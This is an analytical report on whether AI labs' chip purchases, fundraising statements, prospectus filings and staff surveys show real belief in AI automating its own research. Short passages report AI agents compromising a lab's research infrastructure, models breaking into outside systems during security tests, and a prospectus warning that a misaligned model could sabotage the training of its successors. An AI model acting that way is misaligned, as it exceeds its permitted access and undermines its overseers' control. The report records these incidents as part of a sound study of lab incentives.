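The timing also suggests that Anthropic bought more compute because its sales were growing. In February, Amodei already thought the geniuses might be a year or two away, yet in the interview he defended buying less than some rivals. Anthropic signed large contracts in April and May, when its revenue was more than doubling in a quarter. It may also have been freer to buy by then. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's expansion.

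Almost half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. A lab that was sure of RSI by 2028 would care most about having chips before then. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute in 2026, as one would expect from such a lab, but a lab with customers waiting would do the same. The long contracts are harder to interpret because a lab might also sign them for their lower price.

### When belief did run ahead of sales

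The early purchases are better evidence that belief drove spending. The table compares Anthropic's compute costs with its revenue.

| Period | Compute | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | At most $0.1 billion | More than $4 |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | About $4.5 billion | About $1.50 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

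*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) provides the 2023 compute figure, and the 2023 revenue figure is Amodei's recollection of what Anthropic was earning by the end of that year. For 2025, Awesome Capital (2026) reports the compute estimate, and Epoch AI reports the revenue figure, which is a company projection from December 2025.

Sales could not have justified the spending of 2023. Anthropic and its investors were paying for models that didn't exist yet because they believed more compute would produce them. Amodei says he set out that belief in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that a few things, such as raw compute and plentiful data, matter much more than clever methods. If he remembers correctly, he believed in compute long before Anthropic signed its contracts. However, the hypothesis was about what makes AI better,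 and someone could accept it without expecting AI to take over AI research.

By 2026, Anthropic was spending far more on compute than before, but much less per dollar of revenue. It had evidently underestimated its sales. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that this mistake would hurt Anthropic and that Altman had been right to buy more compute.

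Comparing the two labs also weakens the idea that whoever expects powerful AI soonest buys the most compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Amodei's hunch was that the "country of geniuses" would arrive before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The comparison is rough because these are different milestones and OpenAI was the larger company. Amodei's explanation was that some of his competitors hadn't done the sums and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". If he was right, we can't infer any forecast from those competitors' orders.

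Growth rates fit the sales explanation better. Josh You estimates that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, revenue has also grown faster at Anthropic, about tenfold a year compared with 3.4-fold at OpenAI, since each company reached $1 billion in annual revenue. With only two companies to compare, this pattern could be a coincidence.

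### Buying out of fear

Sarma and colleagues treat the investments of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, more than $300 billion a year at the time of writing, as an implicit forecast of AI's future by people with a lot to lose. Language models drafted most of their review, and researchers directed and checked it. They compare those investments with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade. Comparing one project with four companies exaggerates the difference, but the current boom is clearly much larger.

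They also explain why the signal is unreliable. The companies that invest the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the investments don't independently confirm each other. A few very rich companies may lack equally attractive places to invest so much money. And a company that doubts transformative AI will arrive soon may still invest because it would be ruined if a competitor got there first.

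Suppose a company's existing business is worth $500 billion. It thinks there is a 10% chance that automated research will work within five years, and that if it does, any company without enough chips will lose everything. Spending $40 billion on chips is then worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of $50 billion. The company would make this purchase even though it thinks there is a 90% chance that automated research won't work within five years, so an outsider who took the $40 billion as a sign of great confidence in RSI would be mistaken.

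Rivals' orders can also increase how much a company stands to lose. If the company expected to keep half its business after losing the race, the same 10% chance would justify spending only $25 billion. If its competitors then ordered so many chips that the loser would keep nothing, the company could justify spending $50 billion, even though its forecast for RSI hadn't changed.

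## What labs tell the public and investors about automated AI research

A lab's chip orders don't show whether it expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) or fears that a rival will achieve it first. Lab executives' statements about RSI are more direct evidence of what they expect, or at least of what they want other people to expect. If capital commitments influence these statements, labs should make their boldest claims when they most need money, and milder claims to audiences that can sue over false ones.

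| Date | Claim about automated research | What the lab was doing about money |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI sets dates for a research intern and an automated AI researcher | It completes a restructuring the same day and describes $1.4 trillion of plans |
| 20 March 2026 | OpenAI calls a fully automated researcher its "North Star" | It announced a $110 billion funding round in February |
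| Early May 2026 | Anthropic's Jack Clark predicts that AI will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028 | It announces a $65 billion funding round on 28 May |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | It submitted a draft prospectus three days earlier |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has a research intern | It filed confidentially for a listing in the spring or early summer |
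| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors that AI may very soon be dramatically speeding up its progress | Its shares start trading 17 days later |

### OpenAI's research intern

In a broadcast with Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and one that could run its own research projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI had just restructured its business into a more conventional company, which made it easier to raise money.

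Altman wrote that OpenAI was comfortable with $1.4 trillion in commitments because it expected its models' abilities and its revenue to grow. He didn't claim that automated research would pay for the chips, but the research goal depended on having them. He wanted the automated research intern to run on hundreds of thousands of chips. He also wrote that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". That admission is unusual in a sales pitch, but it could help OpenAI if an investor later complained.

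In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven (2026) had reported the same standard in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition to suit the result. But the definition no longer includes the hundreds of thousands of chips.

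According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

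The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning. Researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

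OpenAI has probably met its goal of building an automated research intern, as it defined that goal. However, OpenAI assessed the result itself and used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Its figure for human help covers tasks of up to one working day, while the goal included tasks of several days. An investor who hears that OpenAI has an automated research intern may assume that it needs less supervision than it does.

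OpenAI wrote that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. A promoter would have left these caveats out. The release was also an odd way to seek publicity. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the figures came out over a holiday weekend, alongside an essay in which Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down.

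Willison, an independent software developer, called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI". Belsunces Gonçalves argued that promoters can keep a vague promise alive by renaming it. But OpenAI kept its announced dates and a definition that was already public, so the new name hasn't made the promise harder to check.

### Anthropic's essay

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft prospectus, and published *When AI builds itself* three days later. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the company of trying to stir up excitement before the share sale. Anthropic told Axios that it had always found it best to "socialize the concept" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

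Favaro and Clark are fairly careful in the essay itself. They write that RSI is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set its direction, or AI builds its own successors. They think a stall is unlikely because every ability they can measure is still improving along the same curve, and they think the evidence points to the second future. Anthropic's timeline of its own work ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?".

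Some of the essay's numbers are misleading without the footnotes. In one test, Anthropic picked 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher's choice had turned out badly. Claude saw each session up to that point and proposed what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the proposal to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for a model from the previous November. According to a footnote, when Anthropic instead picked moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's proposal was better only about 20% of the time.

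In another test, Claude made the code for training a small model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. According to a footnote, this isn't the speed-up to expect in real training. Someone who skipped the footnotes would be too optimistic about RSI, but a company trying to create hype could have left them out.

One argument in the essay would appeal to a lab's shareholders. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI began to build its own successors, the pace of progress would depend on how much compute the AI had and how quickly it found better ways to use that compute. Anthropic's compute contracts would look cheaper in that future than in any other.

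A month before the June essay, Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion. The June essay, which Clark co-wrote and many colleagues reviewed, gives no such probability. Anthropic's published language became more cautious as it moved from private fundraising to a public share sale. The reason may be legal, since US law restricts how a company can promote its shares before it publishes a prospectus, or Clark's personal forecast may not have belonged in a company document. Either way, we would expect the opposite if the essay had been written to sell shares.

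### Why the dates prove little

Labs raise money so often that many of their statements will fall near a funding event by chance. Suppose a lab has a funding event every eight weeks, and a critic is suspicious of any statement made within two weeks before or after one. Those windows cover half of all days, so if the lab made five statements on randomly chosen days, there would be a 97% chance that at least one fell inside a window. Even a gap of three days or less, which sounds more damning, would often occur by chance. An eighth of all days are that close to a funding event, so with ten random statements, the chance of at least one such gap is 74%.

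Anthropic had so many deals and filings in 2026 that a critic can pair almost any statement it made that year with a motive. It raised money in May, submitted its draft prospectus in June, published it in October, and amended it and sold its shares in November. It also signed large compute contracts in April, in May and after September. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within about two weeks, both labs warned about AI, released new models and filed confidentially to go public.

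A lab's public statement and its fundraising can also share a cause, such as a strong new model that gives the lab results to report and investors a reason to invest. Much of the evidence in *When AI builds itself* comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and the same model may have helped the company raise money in May.

To test properly whether a lab's finances affect what it says about automated research, researchers would collect all its public statements on the subject over several years. People who didn't know the date or the lab would score each statement for boldness. Researchers could then check whether the scores rose when the lab had more money to raise or larger payments coming due, after allowing for new models and test results. Because a lab may start pitching investors months before it announces a deal, they would also need to know when private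 negotiations began, which outsiders rarely learn.

The most useful additional evidence would be the same executives' private forecasts from the same weeks, which would help separate advertising from belief. Such forecasts sometimes come out in lawsuits. Until someone has them, the best available evidence comes from comparing labs in different financial positions and comparing what one lab tells different audiences.

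### Promises from before the largest contracts

In spring 2023, the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch that Anthropic was showing to investors. Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion over two years, partly to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

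One would expect RSI to produce a lead that nobody can close, but having more customers, data and money could also produce one. OpenAI was more explicit. In July 2023 it set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated researcher for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, so the team would have needed the automated researcher before July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year.

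OpenAI's current target of March 2028 is later than that and covers a wider range of research, so signing hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts doesn't seem to have brought its announced date forward. OpenAI does now give more detail, including measurements of its progress, which it could hardly have published in 2023, when AI was doing very little of its research.

The labs made these promises before they signed their largest contracts, but they already needed money. Anthropic had almost no revenue in early 2023 and was asking investors for billions. Its pitch is good evidence that the later contracts didn't create its ambitions, but it is little help in judging what Anthropic would have said if it hadn't been raising money.

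### Google and Meta

Google can pay for much of its compute out of advertising profits, so it has less need to impress investors. Its claims about automated research have mostly been modest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best, and reported that the system had cut Gemini models' training time by 1%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without people in it.

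Yet Google DeepMind may be automating its research about as fast as its rivals, since its agents reportedly control part of the compute for the next Gemini models. If so, Google's quieter tone fits the theory that labs talk up RSI when they need money. But Hassabis may just be more doubtful about RSI than Altman or Clark. Google's independence from outside capital also has limits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

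Meta is a problem for the theory because it had enormous advertising profits, yet its claims were at least as bold as anything from OpenAI at the time. In a July 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was in sight. However, he published the letter on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, when shareholders wanted to know why it was spending so much on AI. A company that doesn't need to raise money may still need to justify what it has already promised to spend. If that was Zuckerberg's reason, Meta's claims may have had more to do with its commitments than a lab's fundraising pitch does.

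### Start-ups that promised first

Several new companies have raised money to pursue RSI and have far smaller obligations than the labs. The Information reported in June 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million. Inherent, which also wants to achieve RSI, had raised $50 million. A third company, Ricursive, had raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips, which could support RSI by improving the hardware.

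These companies together raised about $1 billion, less than 2% of what Anthropic raised in May. They show that a lab can make the boldest promises about RSI without hundreds of billions of dollars in bills. Some investors will fund such promises before there is much of a product, so any lab that needs money has a reason to make them, however much it has already spent. Selection probably matters too, since people who doubt RSI are unlikely to found a company like Recursive Superintelligence.

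Researchers discuss RSI with each other as well as with investors. In May, OpenAI sponsored a conference on it in San Francisco, and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. A conference can help a lab recruit, but it is an inefficient way to reach investors, so lab researchers apparently find the subject worth their time even when they aren't raising money.

### When shareholders can sue

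A prospectus shows which claims a company will stand behind in court. Regulators don't vouch for those claims, so most of the pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of lawsuits. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's shares sold at $83. If the price fell to $60 because a false statement came to light, buyers could claim up to $23 a share. Anthropic put the size of the offering at 1.127 billion shares, so the claims could reach about $26 billion. Directors and the banks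 that sold the shares can also be liable unless they checked the facts carefully, which gives them a reason to cut anything the company can't support.

The legal threat is much weaker for forecasts. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, although a company can still be liable if it hides facts that undermine the opinion. Executives who have convinced themselves that RSI is near can therefore say so in a prospectus at fairly low legal risk. Comparing a prospectus with a press interview may reveal exaggeration that executives don't believe, but it won't reveal motivated belief.

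A company may lose a lawsuit for leaving out a warning but rarely for including one, so its lawyers have a strong reason to include more. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Anthropic's mention of a danger therefore deserves less weight than any specific fact it gives about that danger.

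A prospectus can also reveal facts about other companies. SpaceX's prospectus gave the monthly price of its compute deal with Anthropic, so Augment could report the price in June, while Anthropic's own draft prospectus was still confidential.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", the phrase that *When AI builds itself* uses for the stage at which Claude trains its successors. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage. On this reading, Anthropic has told its shareholders that its business depends on RSI, although no supplier is known to pay Anthropic for achieving it.

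In Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic says it has to automate research because of its rivals. This is some of the best evidence that labs feel they have to race, because Anthropic can be sued over what it says in a prospectus. It also bears on what they are racing for, since the summary doesn't give Anthropic's bills as a reason. The prospectus does discuss those bills, and Mills reports a warning that if Anthropic fails to meet some obligations, it could default on others and lose access to compute. The claim about rivals is still partly a matter of form, since almost every company warns investors that it may fail if its competitors invent something better.

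Anthropic added its most specific claim in the amendment of 2 November. Rijo quotes a passage in which the company tells investors that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The policy has included a version of this threshold since October 2024, so Anthropic didn't invent it for the share sale. The word "may" makes the claim tentative. But a court could demand to see the internal estimates, so a company that was inventing the acceleration would be taking a serious risk by mentioning them.

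The claim is about faster progress under human direction, which falls well short of RSI. Anthropic treats RSI itself as a danger. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) counts nine safety risks in the prospectus, six of them about AI itself, including RSI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a model with the wrong aims could plant flaws in the training of later models. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

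Mills calls the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. They may both be right, because the warnings are extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is higher than a reader of the risk section would be likely to guess.

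Anthropic was more cheerful in the video it made for investors before its IPO. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, an industry analyst calls Anthropic's essays "marketing gold" and thinks the AI business needs someone other than Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to keep people believing that AI will accelerate. If the analyst is right, the essays also help the companies that sell chips and lend money for data centres. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of having a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses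 fear to win rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this.

The usual reply is that no sensible company advertises by telling people that its product might kill them. Warnings invite regulation and can be used in lawsuits. A warning in the prospectus can protect Anthropic from shareholder lawsuits, but if a model did serious damage, the victims could cite that warning as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the risk. Warnings could also lead investors to value the shares less. An analyst whom the Miami Herald quoted in June suggested modelling how a pause or a forced stop would affect a lab's revenue, and giving labs with weaker safety controls lower valuations.

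This is a good defence of the warnings about danger, but not of the claims about progress. A lab can announce that AI is taking over its research without warning of disaster, and investors have an obvious reason to fund that research. Anthropic seems to have seen it that way. When it was selling shares, it kept RSI as the plan, said less about extinction than its leaders do elsewhere, and talked about miracles. If it had thought that fear sold shares, it would probably have said more about extinction and less about miracles.

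Some of the labs' disclosures make poor advertising. OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, though it had no published prospectus that required it to do so. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, but it could have been sued for leaving this out.

The warnings clearly didn't frighten buyers away from Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83, before the banks took up an option on more. It's impossible to tell whether the warnings attracted any buyers, because Anthropic's revenue had also grown roughly twelvefold in a year. One fund manager who thought the price was too high gave reasons that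 would apply to any software company, such as the size of the market and how well Anthropic could keep competitors out.

Before the prospectus came out, the Miami Herald proposed treating the warning as real if the language about slowing down passed legal review and appeared in the section on risks. That test is too easy, because lawyers tend to favor including warnings. A harder test would require a lab to put a number on its claims. Anthropic has told the press that there is a better than 60% chance of a model training its successor by the end of 2028, and has told shareholders that its internal estimates show research speeding up. If it published those estimates in a later filing, investors could compare them with what Clark told reporters.

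## What people inside the labs believe

Anonymous interviews are better evidence of what researchers think than a lab's press interviews or prospectus, which have investors in the audience. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 anonymous interviews from August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at AI labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

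Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as the intelligence explosion, eight through academic workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They also asked interviewees to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have brought in some sceptics. But people who agree to an interview about automated research probably take the subject more seriously than people who ignore the invitation. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common each view is.

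Twenty of the 25 described automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to master coding before research, but they disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Of the 21 who took a clear position, 12 thought that existing trends would lead to AI that could do the work of human AI researchers. The others expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell which new ideas are worth testing. Only two dismissed recursive self-improvement (RSI) outright, although 16 expressed some doubt that it would lead to explosive growth.

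Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research. University researchers were more divided, and the four former lab researchers gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues had Claude sort the answers into these categories and didn't measure whether a second reader would sort them the same way.

The interviews are some evidence against the idea that labs talk about RSI only to attract money. Lab researchers said RSI came up regularly at work and their leaders encouraged the discussion. The interviews also took place before Altman described $1.4 trillion of plans and Anthropic signed its largest contracts, so most of the commitments are too recent to have caused the gap between labs and universities.

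The interviewees also considered what a lab would do with a model that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 with clear answers, half expected labs to keep it for themselves and four expected them to release it. Twelve mentioned the danger of helping competitors, and ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments. Ten thought financial pressure would push labs to release it. One of them, a start-up founder, said labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. If so, the need for funding pushes a lab to sell its best model, even when using that model for research might be worth more in the long run.

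### Why labs and universities disagree

Field's follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), gives the interviewees' explanations for the gap: people who believe in the technology choose to work at labs, people at labs see progress firsthand, and labs have investors to impress.

A former lab researcher said that people in labs, who see progress at first hand, remember how weak the models were two years earlier and how many arguments against further progress "just turned out to be false". University researchers can also look up old models and failed predictions, but they see new results later and have less compute for testing them.

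The need to impress investors explains what labs announce about recursive self-improvement better than it explains what researchers say in anonymous interviews, where they gain nothing by exaggerating. But it could also explain the interviews if promoting the idea has changed what researchers believe, as arguing an assigned side changed what competitive debaters believed.

University researchers face pressures of their own, so they aren't a neutral comparison. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher said academics feared losing funding over it. Some of the gap may therefore come from university researchers playing down the chance of RSI, rather than from lab researchers playing it up.

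### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. The results appeared in October in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 1,334 employees from all departments and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
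|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 5,000 in November. That implies a response rate of about a quarter, or higher if the company was much smaller in August. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, but even if only 70% of the employees who didn't respond expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the company-wide figure would still be about 76%.

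The public survey had a different sampling problem, because it recruited from an online panel that people choose to join. Unlike the staff survey, it also offered a "don't know" option. Between 12% and 21% of respondents chose it, depending on the question, and the published percentages exclude them. If 15% had no opinion about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% who expected one would be 33% of all respondents. The published figure rose from 39% to 44% when the polling company repeated the survey in September.

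The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's staff exaggerate everything about AI. But present abilities are easier to check than future ones, and people are more prone to wishful thinking when there is less evidence.

Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experiences of AI, which is plausible. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They also followed individual employees over time and found that each produced more after adopting new AI tools. Employees who have seen these changes have a reason to expect more of them. But Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in education, occupation and earlier views about AI, so it would be more useful to compare them with machine-learning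 researchers at universities.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel that includes AI experts. According to its summary of the 2025 surveys, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A critic has argued that the summary misreports the answers to this question, so the figure is only a rough guide.

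The panel was asked about a broader achievement than Anthropic's staff were, which may partly explain why its answer sounds much more cautious. A Nobel-level discovery requires only one success in one field, while the panel's scenario requires AI to excel in several very different fields. The same person could reasonably expect the discovery by 2030 and still doubt the scenario. The panel also answered in 2025, before it could see the 2026 models. Neither question was about RSI, which might require less than the panel's scenario because AI could improve itself without being able to write good novels.

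### Shares and fears

According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by late November. At $1 trillion, an employee's shares that were worth $2 million on the first day would be worth about $1.1 million. Staff with that much at stake have a strong reason to hope that automated research will arrive soon and do no harm.

Many lab staff seem to think that RSI is near and dangerous. If their shares were shaping their beliefs, we would expect them to think it was near and fairly safe. Selection explains the combination better, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, where people already expected powerful AI and feared it.

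Clark's forecast shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue that gives his estimate of at least 60%, he calls the forecast a "reluctant view" because he isn't sure that society is ready. He bases it mainly on public evidence, such as the finding that the best agents improved small models about half as much as human researchers had. He doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to, because most AI research consists of scaling things up and fixing what breaks. Some of the interviewees who expected obstacles disagreed on this point.

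One of Clark's arguments is that investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into organisations that want to automate AI research, so we should "surely expect at least some progress". This is the clearest case of an insider citing investment as a reason to expect progress. The argument is sensible, since money buys chips and researchers, but it becomes circular if investors are relying on forecasts like his. Clark mentions the investment at the end of a long list of technical evidence, so it probably isn't the main reason for his 60% estimate.

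Clark's reluctance is some evidence against wishful thinking, though as a co-founder he could profit from RSI even if he dreads its effects on society. Axios called the announcement of Anthropic's related research agenda "a positioning play" because it strengthened the company's reputation for responsibility.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Some people suspected a stunt because Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus, but State of AI argues that banks preparing a share sale try to prevent such headlines.

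Coxon's expectation of RSI evidently didn't depend on keeping his job. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on RSI. But public resignations are a biased sample, because a researcher who decides that RSI is decades away has little reason to denounce anyone and can quietly take another job.

People who stayed have also said things that could hurt their employers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low and worried mainly about future ones capable of RSI. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to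 slow the AI race* (2026).

These views extend beyond a few senior people. In July, employees of several labs signed a statement saying that leading AI companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow frontier AI development. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the list of signatures, which had 1,134 on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some worried about the consequences, although Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" makes it hard to slow down alone, according to the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

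All this dissent is about danger, so it shows that many employees will contradict their financial interest on safety, but not that they would do so on whether RSI is coming. None of these dissenters said that automated research isn't working, which might be the most damaging thing an employee could tell investors.

### Following the same people

A study could separate the explanations by asking the same people for forecasts at several points in their careers and comparing their answers with those of similar researchers who never joined a lab. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

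| | If experience causes the gap | If selection causes it | If financial incentives cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before applying to a lab | Similar to other researchers | Already bolder | Similar to other researchers |
| After joining | Bolder as they see new results | Little change | Bolder even without new results |
| After leaving but keeping their shares | Little change at first | Little change | Still bolder |
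| After selling their shares | Little change | Little change | Less bold |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab researchers put the chance of an automated AI researcher by 2028 at 60% and university researchers put it at 20%. If the lab researchers had said 45% before applying, selection would explain 25 points of the 40-point gap. If their estimate fell to 55% after they sold their shares, financial incentives would explain about five points. The other ten would come from what they had learned at work, or from the influence of colleagues.

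Researchers would need a forecast from before people apply to a lab, because a candidate trying to impress the lab might become more confident before starting work. People might also sell their shares because they had already lost confidence, so it would help to compare employees whom the company allowed to sell on different dates for reasons unrelated to their views.

No published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from Field and colleagues' interviews with four former lab researchers, who gave their views only once, after leaving. Anthropic could do much of this research itself. Its *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier questionnaire about how staff used AI, asked for each person's name, team and starting date. With similar details, the company could check whether new employees were already as confident as experienced ones, and whether sales staff were surer than researchers,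 as the certainty trough predicts. Staff might answer less frankly with their names attached, so an outside organisation would be better placed to ask. Field suggests that the US government run regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading labs.

### Forecasts that have come due

Past forecasts offer another test. Insiders' forecasts should have been more accurate than outsiders' if insiders are bolder because they know more, but consistently too early if incentives are distorting their views.

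Gizmodo quotes several forecasts by lab leaders, including one from Elon Musk, who founded xAI. The table adds Amodei's forecast about code, which he made at the Council on Foreign Relations, and two others from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Forecast | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI will be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Late 2024 | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Too early, since Claude's share at Anthropic was just over 80% in May 2026 |
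| OpenAI: an AI research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Anthropic staff: Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months | Early 2026 | Apparently right |
| Amodei: AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Altman: AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's term | January 2025 | Open until January 2029 |

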